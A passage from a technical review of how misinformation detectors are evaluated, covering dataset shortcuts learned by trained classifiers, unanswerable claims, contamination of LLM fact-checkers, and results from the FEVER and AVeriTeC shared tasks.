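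The experiment shows that RoBERTa can memorise outlets, but it may also learn other things when the labels are real. On outlets missing from the training data, its average accuracy was 80.4%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, although it ranged from below 60% to over 90% depending on which outlets were in the test. It did best on outlets that resembled training outlets with the same label. In the comparison by Raza, Paulen-Patterson and Ding, RoBERTa may therefore have beaten a fine-tuned Mistral on outlet labels partly because it memorised outlets better.

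For detectors that use sharing patterns, Karn and Jensen (2025), in *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, tested whether the patterns contribute anything on GossipCop and PolitiFact. They compared five graph networks with a simple network that averages the data on all the posts about a story and ignores who shared from whom. On GossipCop, the simple network was 90.8% accurate, four of the graph networks scored between 91% and 92%, and the best reached 96.1%. On PolitiFact, the simple network had 74.3% and the best graph network 82.7%, but with only 314 stories the margins of error overlap. (The paper's text gives the simple network higher scores than its table, which would make the gaps smaller.)

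Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers rewired the links at random. This is probably because more than 75% of the posts connect directly to the original article, so the graph contains little more than a list of posts. Data on the posts may still be useful, since the simple network uses it too. But a high score for a graph network on these two datasets is weak evidence that it has learned how false stories spread.

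### Claims that nobody could judge

Shortcuts make trained detectors look better than they are. Unanswerable claims can distort the comparison even if the labels are correct. To find out how common they are, eight annotators, three of them authors of the audit by Thibault and colleagues, rated 1,230 claims from 29 datasets. They sorted the claims into three groups:

- **Answerable from the text.** One claim says that Bill Clinton's death was ruled a homicide by poison. It names the person and the event, and Clinton is alive.
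- **Answerable with a web search.** Another claim says that a law lets people go running during Spain's state of alarm. A checker would have to find the law, but the country and the subject are clear.
- **Not answerable.** A third claim says that COVID-19 cases are rising because testing is rising. This may be true of one place and month and false of another, and the claim mentions neither.

Each of the eight annotators found at least half of the claims they rated impossible to judge without a search. The researchers passed a dataset if at least 75% of its claims could be answered with the help of a search. Only five of the 29 datasets passed: FEVER, FEVEROUS, HoVer, FaVIQ and Climate-Fever. Those that failed included LIAR, LIAR-New, PHEME, TruthSeeker2023, Twitter15 and Twitter16.

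The datasets with the clearest claims tend to be the least like the misinformation people encounter, apart from Climate-Fever, which contains real claims about the climate. The claims in FEVER, FEVEROUS and HoVer come from Wikipedia sentences or from question-and-answer pairs, which tend to name people and places in full. Politicians and Twitter users rely on context, which is lost when a dataset keeps only their words. Datasets of longer texts did better, with six of nine passing, but only an LLM rated them.

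Unanswerable claims can make the less capable system score higher. Suppose a test has 100 claims, 60 answerable and 40 not. An LLM gets 48 of the 60 right and guesses on the other 40, getting 20 right, so its accuracy is 68%. A trained detector gets 39 of the 60 right, but it has learned that vague claims in this dataset are usually false, and it gets 34 of the other 40 right. Its accuracy is 73%, 5 points higher than the LLM's, even though it is worse at judging the answerable claims.

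Something close to this happened on LIAR-New, where RoBERTa beat GPT-4 only on the statements that lacked context.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports a related effect in tests of whether a text supports a claim. Correcting wrong labels and removing ambiguous items changed the ranking of four systems with similar scores: OpenAI's o1, two versions of the reasoning model R1, and MiniCheck, which is fine-tuned for the task. On the ambiguous items alone, the small Llama 3.1 8B outscored o1. The researchers suspect that the conventions for labelling such items differ between benchmarks, and that an LLM can't infer them without examples.

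### How far to trust the checks

The annotators rated only about 42 claims per dataset, so a result of 75% has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 42), or about 7 percentage points. A dataset near the 75% mark could easily fall on the other side of it with a different sample.

Whether a claim is answerable is also a matter of judgement. Pairs of annotators agreed on 77% of the claims, with a moderate kappa of 0.52. A majority vote would not settle the disputed claims, because one annotator may notice a second meaning that the others missed. Thibault and colleagues therefore calculated each dataset's share of unanswerable claims twice, once counting disputed claims as answerable and once as unanswerable, and averaged the two. Many datasets had a large share of unanswerable claims even when disputed claims were counted as answerable.

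The researchers tested whether GPT-4o with web search scored lower on datasets with more unanswerable claims. They found a correlation of 0.56 between a dataset's share of answerable claims and GPT-4o's score, which accounts for about a third of the variation in scores between datasets. For individual claims, however, answerability hardly predicted whether GPT-4o would be right (macro-F1 of 56, where chance is 50). Luck could explain some of this, since a system can guess the intended meaning of a vague claim or find the right page by accident. Datasets with many vague claims may also be harder in other ways. For this test, GPT-4o rather than the human annotators judged whether claims were answerable, as well as whether they were true.

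A dataset that passes the keyword check may still contain shortcuts, because some don't depend on any particular word. Wan and colleagues ran the reversal test described above for tone on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. On GossipCop, DeBERTa's accuracy was 25.6%, compared with 79.1% after training on a random selection. On PHEME it was 42.1%, compared with 82.5%. As with tone, the results show that DeBERTa can pick up the cue, but not how much it relies on it in the original data.

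### Shortcuts and the size of DeBERTa's lead

Dell'Oglio and colleagues compared models on ten datasets, warning that scores on a single dataset may largely reflect its peculiarities. At least five of the ten were also audited, in the same or a slightly different version, so it is possible to check whether DeBERTa's lead over few-shot Qwen3-32B depends on how easily a few words predict the label.

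| Dataset | 40 keywords (macro-F1) | DeBERTa (F1) | Qwen3-32B (F1) | DeBERTa's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isot (general news) | 91.8 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Horne (political news) | 72.2 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Celebrity | 64.0 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Fakes (war in Syria) | 51.5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| LIAR (political statements) | 39.5 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

DeBERTa clearly leads only on the three datasets that fail the keyword check. The Syrian dataset is the only one of the 45 that passes all three audit checks, and neither system does better than guessing on it.

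This is the pattern one would expect if much of the trained detectors' advantage came from shortcuts specific to particular datasets, but five datasets are too few to prove it. Horne also counts satire as real news, which lowers Qwen's score for a reason unrelated to shortcuts. And where both systems do little better than guessing, neither can be far ahead.

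## Tests for answers the model already knew

LLMs can score well on an old dataset because their training data may already contain the answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Trained detectors have a different problem, which is that they can score well on a flawed dataset by learning its shortcuts.

### When prior knowledge is a fair advantage

AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims from fact-checking organisations, includes the claim that Kanye West was running for US president in 2020. An LLM's training data may include a fact-check of that claim and its verdict. It may also include ordinary news reports about the campaign, which are just as good for verifying the claim. For many other claims, general background knowledge is enough.

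*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of AI agents that search the web, argues that broad knowledge from training can cover the facts a benchmark asks about even if no text from the benchmark leaked. The usual checks search the training data for copies of the test items, so they would miss most of the answers a model already knew.

Whether prior knowledge is an unfair advantage depends on what the system is for. Old rumours return, so an LLM that has memorised their fact-checks is useful. Quelle and Bovet (2023), in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, accept that memorised fact-checks may be enough for past claims, but warn that this ability may not carry over to new ones. When a story breaks, no fact-check exists yet, so a high score on old claims is weak evidence of how well the LLM will judge it.

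Background knowledge is harder to classify, because human fact-checkers use it too. Lu and Setiawan would allow it, since they judge a system by what it could have known when the claim appeared. He and colleagues count it as contamination, because they want to test whether a system can find evidence on the web. Their contamination figures therefore include knowledge that would be a legitimate advantage in practice.

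### Hiding the names

Lu and Setiawan tested how much a model's verdicts depend on recognising the people, places and dates in a claim. They asked Qwen3-14B, an LLM from 2025, whether AVeriTeC claims were true or false, without any evidence. Then they replaced the names and dates with placeholders and asked again. The Kanye West claim became a statement that an unnamed rapper was running for president of an unnamed country, and the probability Qwen assigned to "true" fell from 1.00 to 0.00.

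The test covers the 2,554 claims in which the software found something to hide.

| Measure | Names visible | Names hidden | Always answering "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.710 | 0.678 | 0.679 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.640 | 0.502 | 0.405 |
| Recall of true claims | 0.421 | 0.131 | 0 |
| Recall of false claims | 0.846 | 0.937 | 1 |

Hiding the names hardly changes accuracy because two large effects nearly cancel out. Of the 819 true claims, Qwen recognised about 345 with the names visible and 107 with them hidden, a loss of 238. Of the 1,735 false claims, it got about 158 more right with the names hidden. The net loss is 80 claims, or 3% of the total. Qwen got more false claims right because it answered "false" more often, for 92% of all claims instead of 76%, not because it had become better at spotting them.

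Memorised outcomes may explain the result, but so may the information lost in masking. Nobody could check a claim about an unnamed rapper, so even a careful fact-checker with no knowledge of the outcome would do worse on the masked version. The masking software also mislabelled some terms. It treated COVID-19 as a person in the claim that Russia had developed a vaccine to fight COVID-19, so the masked claim was about a vaccine to fight somebody. Qwen's switch to "false" on that claim is therefore not good evidence of memorisation.

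To separate the two explanations, Lu and Setiawan ran the same test on GPT-2-XL. Its training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims, so it cannot have memorised most of the outcomes. Masking raised its recall of true claims from 0.394 to 0.686, whereas recall should also have fallen for this model if masking merely made the claims harder to judge. For phi-4, a second recent model, recall fell from 0.277 to 0.039, as it had for Qwen. Lu and Setiawan conclude that most of Qwen's drop comes from memorised outcomes.

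GPT-2-XL is a weak control, however. Even with the names visible, its accuracy was 0.606, worse than always answering "false". Its scores imply that it answered "true" for 39% of the true claims and 29% of the false ones, so masking could do little to reduce its already weak ability to tell them apart. It also has far less general knowledge about the people and places named, which masking blocks as well. A better control would be a capable modern model trained only on text up to 2017.

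The researchers also considered whether masking just pushes each model towards its default answer. They argue that this would affect true and false claims equally, whereas Qwen's average probability for "true" fell by 0.279 on true claims and only 0.089 on false ones. But that probability started higher on true claims, so it could fall further. In relative terms, the number of "true" verdicts fell by 69% on true claims and 59% on false ones, a much smaller difference.

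The test shows that Qwen needs the names to recognise true claims, and that accuracy can hide this. It remains unclear how much of the effect comes from knowing the outcome, rather than from background knowledge or from having a claim that makes sense.

Lu and Setiawan also tried to build a detector that relies less on the outcome. They trained a small classifier on Qwen's activations and had another LLM write a short statement of how each story turned out. They then measured how much the classifier's internal representation helped predict that statement, beyond what the retrieved evidence revealed. Shrinking the representation from eight numbers to two reduced this measure from 0.168 to 0.046, while macro-F1 fell only from 0.607 to 0.577. With one number, the measure fell to 0.029 and macro-F1 to 0.512.

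This suggests that a detector can discard much of its information about outcomes with a modest loss in performance. However, 41% of the outcome statements contain a negation or a word that hints at the verdict, and such statements are more common for false claims. The measure therefore partly detects the label itself, which any working detector has to represent.

### Writing the fact-check from memory

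He and colleagues looked for contamination claim by claim. Their procedure compares what an LLM can write from memory with what professional fact-checkers published:

1. The LLM gets the claim and writes a fact-checking article, without web search.
2. GPT-4o mini extracts the pieces of evidence from this article and from the professional one.
3. An algorithm pairs the pieces one to one, so that the total similarity of the pairs is as high as possible.
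4. The researchers divide that total by the number of pieces in the professional article.

The score for a claim is therefore

*s* = (sum of the similarities of the matched pairs) ÷ (number of pieces of evidence in the professional article)

If the professional article contains four pieces of evidence and the LLM's article matches three of them, with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) ÷ 4, or 0.6. The researchers use three measures of similarity. Two compare meaning and have a threshold of 0.6, while the third compares wording and has a threshold of 0.25. They count a claim as potentially contaminated for a model if its scores reach all three thresholds.

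They applied this to 901 English claims published between October and December 2025, after every cut-off date stated by the models' developers. Each LLM then checked the claims with web search, using the DEFAME system. The table shows macro-F1 for the contaminated claims, the rest, and the 154 claims that stayed below every threshold for all six models.

| Model | Stated cut-off | Share contaminated (%) | Contaminated claims | Other claims | 154 clean claims |
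|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 17.1 | 57.7 | 52.8 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | 23.0 | 56.4 | 46.8 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | January 2025 | 22.9 | 61.1 | 52.5 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | January 2025 | 20.1 | 61.2 | 49.9 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | not known | 20.3 | 54.8 | 52.6 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | not known | 29.3 | 57.5 | 47.2 | 47.0 |

So between 17% and 29% of these new claims were still potentially contaminated. One of them, from November 2025, was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. Although the claim was new, it could be checked against older facts. The US Constitution has required senators to be at least 30 since the eighteenth century, and Barron Trump was born in March 2006, so he would be 22. Both the LLM and the professional fact-check used this argument, although it shows only that he could not serve, not that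 he never announced a run.

Anyone could have known both facts in November 2025, so by Lu and Setiawan's standard the LLM had no unfair advantage. If LLMs can assess a good share of new claims this way, that is an advantage over a fine-tuned BERT, which contains far less usable knowledge of this kind.

GPT-4o mini's result supports the view that much of the contamination comes from old facts. Its training data ends about two years before the claims appeared, yet more of the claims were contaminated for it than for GPT-5.2, whose data ends in August 2025. If recent news were the main source, one would expect GPT-5.2 to have more contaminated claims. The number of pieces of evidence each model writes may also play a part, because each extra piece is another chance of a match and can raise the score but never lower it.

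### How much contamination raises the scores

Every model did better on its contaminated claims. The gap was largest for Gemini 3.0 Flash, at 11.34 points of macro-F1, and smallest for DeepSeek, at 2.22. The gaps for DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 were not statistically significant.

The contaminated claims may also be easier for other reasons. A claim about a well-known law or past event is easier to look up, even for someone who has never heard of it. He and colleagues found that the models tried fewer angles when searching for evidence on contaminated claims. Gemini 3.0 Pro changed direction 1.22 times per contaminated claim, compared with 1.54 times for the other claims. They take this as a sign that prior knowledge shortens the search, but good search results would shorten it too. They also checked that the two groups of claims are similar in topic and style, but claims can be similar in both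 without being equally easy to look up.

The method for detecting contamination is also imperfect. Its two measures of meaning agreed with human judgements on 76% and 82% of a sample. Even on contaminated claims, with web search available, the models were only 58% to 75% accurate, so a model that can reproduce much of the evidence evidently does not always reach the right verdict.

Contamination inflates accuracy on a whole benchmark by less than the headline figure, because most of the claims are not contaminated. Gemini 3.0 Flash's accuracy was 74.6% on the contaminated fifth and 66.8% on the rest, or 68.4% overall, so removing the contaminated claims lowers its accuracy by 1.6 points. Across the six models, the drop ranges from 1.0 to 3.2 points. The effect could be much larger on old datasets, where more claims are likely to be contaminated.

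The ranking also changed, with Gemini 3.0 Flash having the highest macro-F1 on contaminated claims and GPT-5.2 the highest on the others. But the top three models on the other claims are within 0.4 points of each other, and each model has its own set of contaminated claims, so the models were not compared on exactly the same claims.

The 154 clean claims avoid that problem because all six models judged the same ones. DeepSeek had the highest macro-F1, 55.9, about 4 points ahead of GPT-5.2, but only 19 of the claims are true, so a few verdicts could change the order. On this stricter selection, four models scored less than 2 points below their results on the uncontaminated claims, while DeepSeek scored 3 points higher and GPT-4o mini almost 8 points lower.

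### Claims from before and after the cut-off

A simpler test is to compare a model's performance on claims from before and after its knowledge cut-off. A sudden drop would suggest that prior knowledge had raised the earlier scores. Researchers who tried this reached different conclusions, partly because other things changed over the same period.

Quelle and Bovet tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 3,000 PolitiFact claims from 2007 to 2022, with 500 for each of the six ratings. Accuracy tended to rise over the years, even without web search, and did not drop suddenly after the models' stated training cut-off of September 2021. The researchers suggest that later training on human feedback may have given the models newer information.

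A change in the mix of claims could also hide a drop in accuracy. Without search, GPT-3.5 was right on about 84% of the false claims and 43% of the true ones. PolitiFact has shifted towards checking false claims, which make up 44% of the LIAR test set and about 85% of LIAR-New. The study balanced the ratings over the whole period but not within each year, so its later claims are probably mostly false. An increase from 50% to 80% false claims would by itself raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from about 64% to 76%.

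*Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) has the same problem in a more extreme form. Fontana, Corso and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Mixtral models on 25 true and 25 false claims for each year from 2013 to 2023, and on 30 true and 470 false claims from 2024. For the 2024 claims, F1 was lower on the true class and higher on the false class.

This could happen without any change in the model's ability. Suppose a model always correctly labels 70% of true claims and 70% of false ones. On the balanced years, its F1 is 0.70 for both classes. On the 2024 claims, it correctly labels 21 of the 30 true claims but also labels 141 false claims as true. Its F1 drops to 0.22 for the true class and rises to 0.81 for the false class. The pattern Fontana and colleagues report is therefore not evidence of contamination.

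Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, collected 61,514 claims in 30 languages and found no clear drop in accuracy after the training cut-off for most models and languages. They point out that new claims may concern old events and that companies may update closed models after the stated date. Refusals could also hide a drop, because if a model declines the claims it knows least about, its accuracy on the rest may not fall. GPT-4o declined to classify 43% of the claims, and its 73% accuracy covers only the ones it answered.

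Other studies do find a drop. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy was 70.1% on items from before 2024 and 48.7% on later ones. The most convincing evidence comes from *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight LLMs without web search on 2,500 claims, 100 from each quarter between early 2020 and early 2026. Half the claims in each quarter are acceptable and half are false or misleading, so the mix of labels cannot explain a change over time.

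The models rated each claim from −1 to 1, and the researchers averaged the squared errors. A confident verdict in the wrong direction has a squared error of 4, while always answering 0, for "not enough information", gives an average of about 1. After the cut-offs, the average error rose from roughly 0.6 to over 0.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7. The error also rose on claims without images or video, so the growing share of videos does not explain the rise. Because the error rose after each model's own cut-off, it is less likely that the cause was claims becoming harder in general.

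The researchers also tested the models on 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, after all the models' cut-offs. The accuracy figures below count undecided answers as wrong, which is why some models score under 50%.

| Model, without search | Accuracy, 2020–2026 (%) | Accuracy, early 2026 (%) | Error on true claims, early 2026 | Error on false claims, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3 | 81.1 | 1.21 | 0.05 |
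| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.7 | 81.4 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 82.2 | 77.2 | 1.06 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 62.2 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 74.4 | 69.8 | 1.40 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 45.3 | 1.42 | 0.25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.1 | 44.2 | 1.27 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.3 | 42.0 | 1.18 | 0.24 |

All eight models were less accurate on the newest claims, by 5 to 19 points. The difference between old and new claims is probably larger, because the first column includes some claims from after the cut-offs. Most errors on the newest claims were true claims labelled false. In the masking test, Qwen3-14B also mostly answered "false" once the names were removed. LLMs seem to label unfamiliar claims false, which works well on datasets where most claims are false.

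Even so, the two best models were right on about 81% of the newest claims without any search. They may have used background knowledge, the plausibility of the claim or signs of manipulation in the images. About half of the claims in VeriTaS are false claims that LLMs rewrote to be true, so their wording could reveal that they are true. Rothermel and colleagues checked for this and found that models had no consistent advantage on the rewritten claims.

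Cut-off dates are imprecise. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date, and recommends the model's release date as a safer limit. Researchers can also estimate the real cut-off by measuring how well a model predicts newspaper articles from each month, as *Dated Data* (2024) does. For several models, the predictions got worse in early 2020, when the web pages in their training data end.

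The absence of a drop in scores after a model's training cut-off does not rule out contamination either. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) tested models on two kinds of question based on scientific papers. When models had to fill in words missing from the abstracts, they usually did worse on papers from after their cut-off. On multi-step problems that an LLM had written from the same kind of papers, they did slightly better after the cut-off, by 2.2 points on average. Rewording can evidently hide what a model has memorised. The researchers report the same effect on programming problems and on factual questions based on Wikipedia. They did not test fact-checking, but many fact-checking datasets also contain reworded claims.

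### No trained detector on the clean claims

The results from He and colleagues and from Lu and Setiawan are evidence that LLM scores are inflated. Neither study tested a trained detector that works without an LLM, so they don't show that trained detectors would overtake LLMs if the inflation were removed.

Fontana and colleagues included a fine-tuned RoBERTa, which beat all the LLMs at judging claims. But they do not report separating its training and test claims by date, so RoBERTa may have learned from claims that appeared at the same time as the test claims, or that repeated them. On LIAR-New, where most verdicts came after GPT-4's cut-off, GPT-4 did better than RoBERTa with one prompt and worse with another.

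When Dell'Oglio and colleagues tested detectors on unfamiliar datasets, Qwen3-32B's median F1 was 0.235 higher than DeBERTa's. If contamination had inflated Qwen3-32B's score by 5 to 19 points, the size of the falls in the VeriTaS table, removing it would reduce that lead but not eliminate it. This comparison is rough because the tasks, models and measures differ, and the full effect of the cut-off may be larger than those figures.

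The 154 clean claims from He and colleagues would suit a direct test of this. RoBERTa dates from 2019, so its original training data cannot contain the events of late 2025, and the researchers could fine-tune it only on older fact-checks. Accuracy would be a poor measure because fact-checkers refuted 105 of the 154 claims. Always answering "refuted" would score 68% on accuracy, higher than all six LLMs, but 27 on macro-F1, lower than all of them.

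## Claim verification with retrieved evidence

In most of the tests above, the LLM could use only the wording of a claim and what it had learned in training. A system that can look up evidence depends less on its training, which matters most for new claims. But it has to find the evidence as well as judge it.

### Finding evidence and judging it

A verification system finds documents, selects the most relevant passages and then gives a verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Confirming the claim takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. A keyword search for the claim should find the first passage but could easily miss the third, which shares only the word "France" with the claim. A system can also search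 by meaning, or search again for "Alder" once it has the second passage. The component that gives the verdict, often called the judge, receives only the selected passages, at most eight in this study.

A single accuracy figure for the whole system doesn't show how well it finds evidence and how well it judges claims from that evidence. Suppose a trained system finds adequate evidence for 90 of 100 claims and judges 80% of those correctly, while an LLM system finds it for 70 claims and judges 95% of those correctly. If neither gets any other claims right, the trained system scores 72% and the LLM system 66.5%, even though the LLM system is more accurate when it has adequate evidence.

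Pavlíček and colleagues measured how much the evidence matters by having one model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, judge 293 claims under two search conditions. The claims came from FEVER, its deliberately harder successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC. In one condition, the system searched a small store that held only the evidence human annotators had selected. In the other, it searched all of Wikipedia or, for AVeriTeC, a large collection of web pages. In a separate test, ten LLMs judged the same claims from identical passages.

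| Dataset | Small store, accuracy (%) | Full store, accuracy (%) | Ten LLM judges, identical passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81.0 | 62.0 | 72.0–85.0 |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74.2 | 57.0 | 60.2–79.6 |
| AVeriTeC | 65.0 | 36.0 | 48.0–72.0 |

Moving to the full evidence store lowered scores by 17 to 29 points. The best and worst of the ten judges differed by 13 to 24 points, so the choice of evidence store can matter as much as the choice of LLM.

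The drop on the Wikipedia claims came mainly from FEVER claims labelled "not enough information", where the judge got 24 of 34 right with the small store and 6 with the full one. The small store often contained nothing on the subject, so the judge abstained. The full store contained related pages, and the judge then usually gave a definite verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether those pages supported the verdicts, so some of the verdicts may be reasonable. On the claims that Wikipedia can settle, the judge got 57 of 66 right with the small store and 56 with the full one, so failed searches don't explain most of the drop.

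On AVeriTeC, the small and full stores differed in content as well as size. The small stores held the annotators' own short answers, while the full ones held raw web pages. For 60 of the 99 claims whose annotators had cited a web page, at least one cited page was missing from the full store.

The system in this study withdraws verdicts that fail certain automatic checks, which lowered its accuracy on AVeriTeC from 71% to 65%. One check is meant to detect claims about what somebody said. The claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" triggered it because the software treated "states" as a verb.

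### From FEVER to AVeriTeC

FEVER made it possible to score the search separately, because its annotators recorded which Wikipedia sentences support or refute each claim. A search succeeds if it returns at least one complete set of those sentences. Teams competed with trained pipelines that retrieved evidence and then compared it with the claim. According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), the second competition, FEVER 2.0, had "builders" who made such systems, "breakers" who wrote claims to defeat them, and "fixers" who used those claims to improve them.

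FEVER is less useful for testing whether LLMs can find evidence. In the audit by Thibault and colleagues, GPT-4 reached an F1 of 89.2% on FEVER without search and 88.6% with it. GPT-4 had probably learned most of the facts in training, since they come from Wikipedia.

AVeriTeC uses real-world claims. One, from November 2020, is that the USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. The evidence consists of questions with answers from the web. The answers show that emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The claim's label is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

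*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how annotators tested whether the evidence was sufficient. One annotator wrote the questions and answers and chose a verdict. A second annotator, seeing only the claim and those questions and answers, independently chose a verdict. If the two disagreed, a new pair tried, and if that pair also disagreed, the organisers dropped the claim.

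AVeriTeC competitors could use a collection of documents for each claim, 955 on average. The organisers had built it with Google searches based partly on the annotators' own questions and answers, which a real fact-checking system would not have. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports how well different searches did on a sample of 20 claims. Searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for 6 claims. Questions written by a model found it for 9, questions written by annotators for 16, and the full set of searches used to build the collection for 19. Scores on AVeriTeC's collections therefore probably overstate how well the same systems would do on the open web.

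### The 2024 competition

In the 2024 competition, a correct verdict earned a point only if its evidence scored at least 0.25. The organisers scored the evidence by comparing a system's questions and answers with the annotators', using METEOR, a similarity measure that mainly compares wording.

Of the 21 submissions, 18 beat the organisers' baseline. The table shows the two best teams, all three teams that reported using a trained encoder for the verdict, and some LLM systems with similar evidence scores.

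| Team | Model giving the verdict | Average evidence score | AVeriTeC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUDA_MAI (winner) | GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| HUMANE | Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Data-Wizards | Mixtral 8x22B | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| MA-Bros-H | Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| SK_DU | DeBERTa | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| UPS | BERT | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| FZI-WIM | Llama 3 70B | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| IKR3-UNIMIB | BERT | 0.24 | 0.18 |
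| Baseline | BERT | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The winner scored almost three times as high as the best team with a trained encoder, but much of that gap comes from the evidence the teams retrieved. Two teams in the table had an average evidence score of 0.27, and the one using Mixtral 8x22B scored 0.33 while the one using BERT scored 0.21. Two others had an average of 0.24, and the one using Llama 3 70B scored 0.27 while the one using BERT scored 0.18. With 2,214 test claims, these differences of 12 and 9 points are too large to be chance. They suggest that the LLMs judged claims more accurately, though the advantage is far smaller than the 41 points between GPT-4o and DeBERTa. The comparison is rough, because two teams with the same average evidence score can differ in how many claims reach the threshold.

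The scoring also rewarded teams for submitting more evidence, up to ten pieces per claim. The five best teams submitted more than nine pieces on average, while the DeBERTa team submitted three. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that even adding duplicates of each question slightly raised the baseline's score.

The METEOR evidence scores also had almost no correlation (0.005) with people's ratings of how well a sample of the evidence covered the reference evidence. One system's evidence contradicted the reference evidence by giving different numbers, but it scored well because the wording was similar.

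The winning score of 63% counts correct verdicts with inadequate evidence as errors, so it differs from ordinary accuracy. About 64% of the test claims are refuted, so a system with perfect evidence that always answered "refuted" would have scored slightly higher than the winner, TUDA_MAI. TUDA_MAI also gave other verdicts, and it scored 0.73 on refuted claims and 0.64 on supported ones, but only 0.12 on claims with not enough evidence and 0.19 on those with conflicting evidence.

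### Smaller models in 2025

Most of the leading systems in 2024 relied on commercial LLMs, which are costly and can change without notice. For 2025, the organisers allowed only models with publicly available parameters. Each system had to run on a single graphics card with 23 GB of memory, use no outside services, and average no more than a minute per claim. The 1,000 test claims dated from 2024.

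The organisers also replaced METEOR. An LLM now splits the reference evidence into single facts and checks how many of them the system's evidence supports:

recall = (reference facts that the retrieved evidence supports) ÷ (all reference facts)

A verdict counts only if evidence recall is above 0.5. If the evidence on US emissions is split into three facts (the 2007 figure, the 2017 figure and the rise in 2018), a system that finds only the first has a recall of 0.33 and gets no credit, even for the right verdict. A system that finds the first two has a recall of 0.67 and passes, although it misses the 2018 rise, which is what makes the claim misleading. The new score correlates better with human ratings of coverage, at about 0.40.

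| System | LLM giving the verdict | Evidence recall | AVeriTeC score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTU AIC (winner) | Qwen3-14B | 0.48 | 33.2 |
| CTU AIC, modified by the organisers | GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 31.8 |
| HUMANE (second) | Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 0.43 | 27.1 |
| CTU AIC, modified by the organisers | GPT-4o | 0.44 | 26.9 |
| Baseline | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 20.2 |

The claims, the evidence score and the permitted models all changed between the 63% and 33% results, so the drop does not mean that fact-checking systems got worse. The results show that a 14-billion-parameter model on modest hardware can compete with GPT-4o in the same pipeline, but Akhtar and colleagues had not adapted the pipeline to GPT-4o and call the comparison preliminary. GPT-4o also wrote the questions and answers in place of Qwen, so part of its lower score comes from weaker evidence.

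None of the seven teams used BERT or a similar encoder to give verdicts, so the 2025 results do not show how LLMs compare with older trained detectors. The second-placed team did fine-tune its LLM. The winning team did no fine-tuning and instead added similar claims from AVeriTeC's training data to the prompt as examples.

### Judges with the same evidence

To compare the verdicts of a small trained checker and an LLM, researchers have to give both the same evidence. Yang, Zhou and colleagues did this when they tested RoE-FND. GPT-4o mini did worse than the best trained systems when prompted directly, but about as well or better with RoE-FND's extra steps.

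On the narrower task of judging whether a text supports a claim, the fine-tuned MiniCheck scored about as well as the much larger o1 and R1 in *Verifying the Verifiers*. So a small trained checker can come close to a strong LLM when the evidence is provided. The 2024 competition results suggest the opposite, but the teams used different evidence.

A larger LLM isn't always a better judge either. In the ten-judge test by Pavlíček and colleagues, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72% on AVeriTeC, while the 122-billion-parameter one scored 66%, the same as answering "refuted" every time. On FEVER, the larger model led 84% to 80%. With about 100 claims per dataset, neither difference is conclusive. The researchers had also used these claims while developing their system around the 9-billion-parameter model, which may have favored that model. The test included only LLMs, not trained encoders.

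A classifier trained on claims with evidence does not necessarily use the evidence. On AVeriTeC, the classifier that Lu and Setiawan trained on Qwen3-14B's activations had a macro-F1 of 0.626 when Qwen was given only the claim and 0.607 when it was also given up to five pieces of evidence. The classifier apparently relied on the claim and on information Qwen had retained from its training. Compressing the activations may have removed some of the information from the evidence, so a fully fine-tuned model might use the evidence better.

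### Searches that do not help

Thibault and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 24 datasets, once without search and once with a tool for searching the web. Search raised the F1 score on 14 datasets and lowered it on 10. The average change was a loss of 0.4 points. These are some of the largest changes, with FEVER for comparison:

| Dataset | Without search (F1, %) | With search (F1, %) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
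| IFND (Indian news) | 42.0 | 56.5 | +14.5 |
| Snopes Fact-news | 81.4 | 90.6 | +9.2 |
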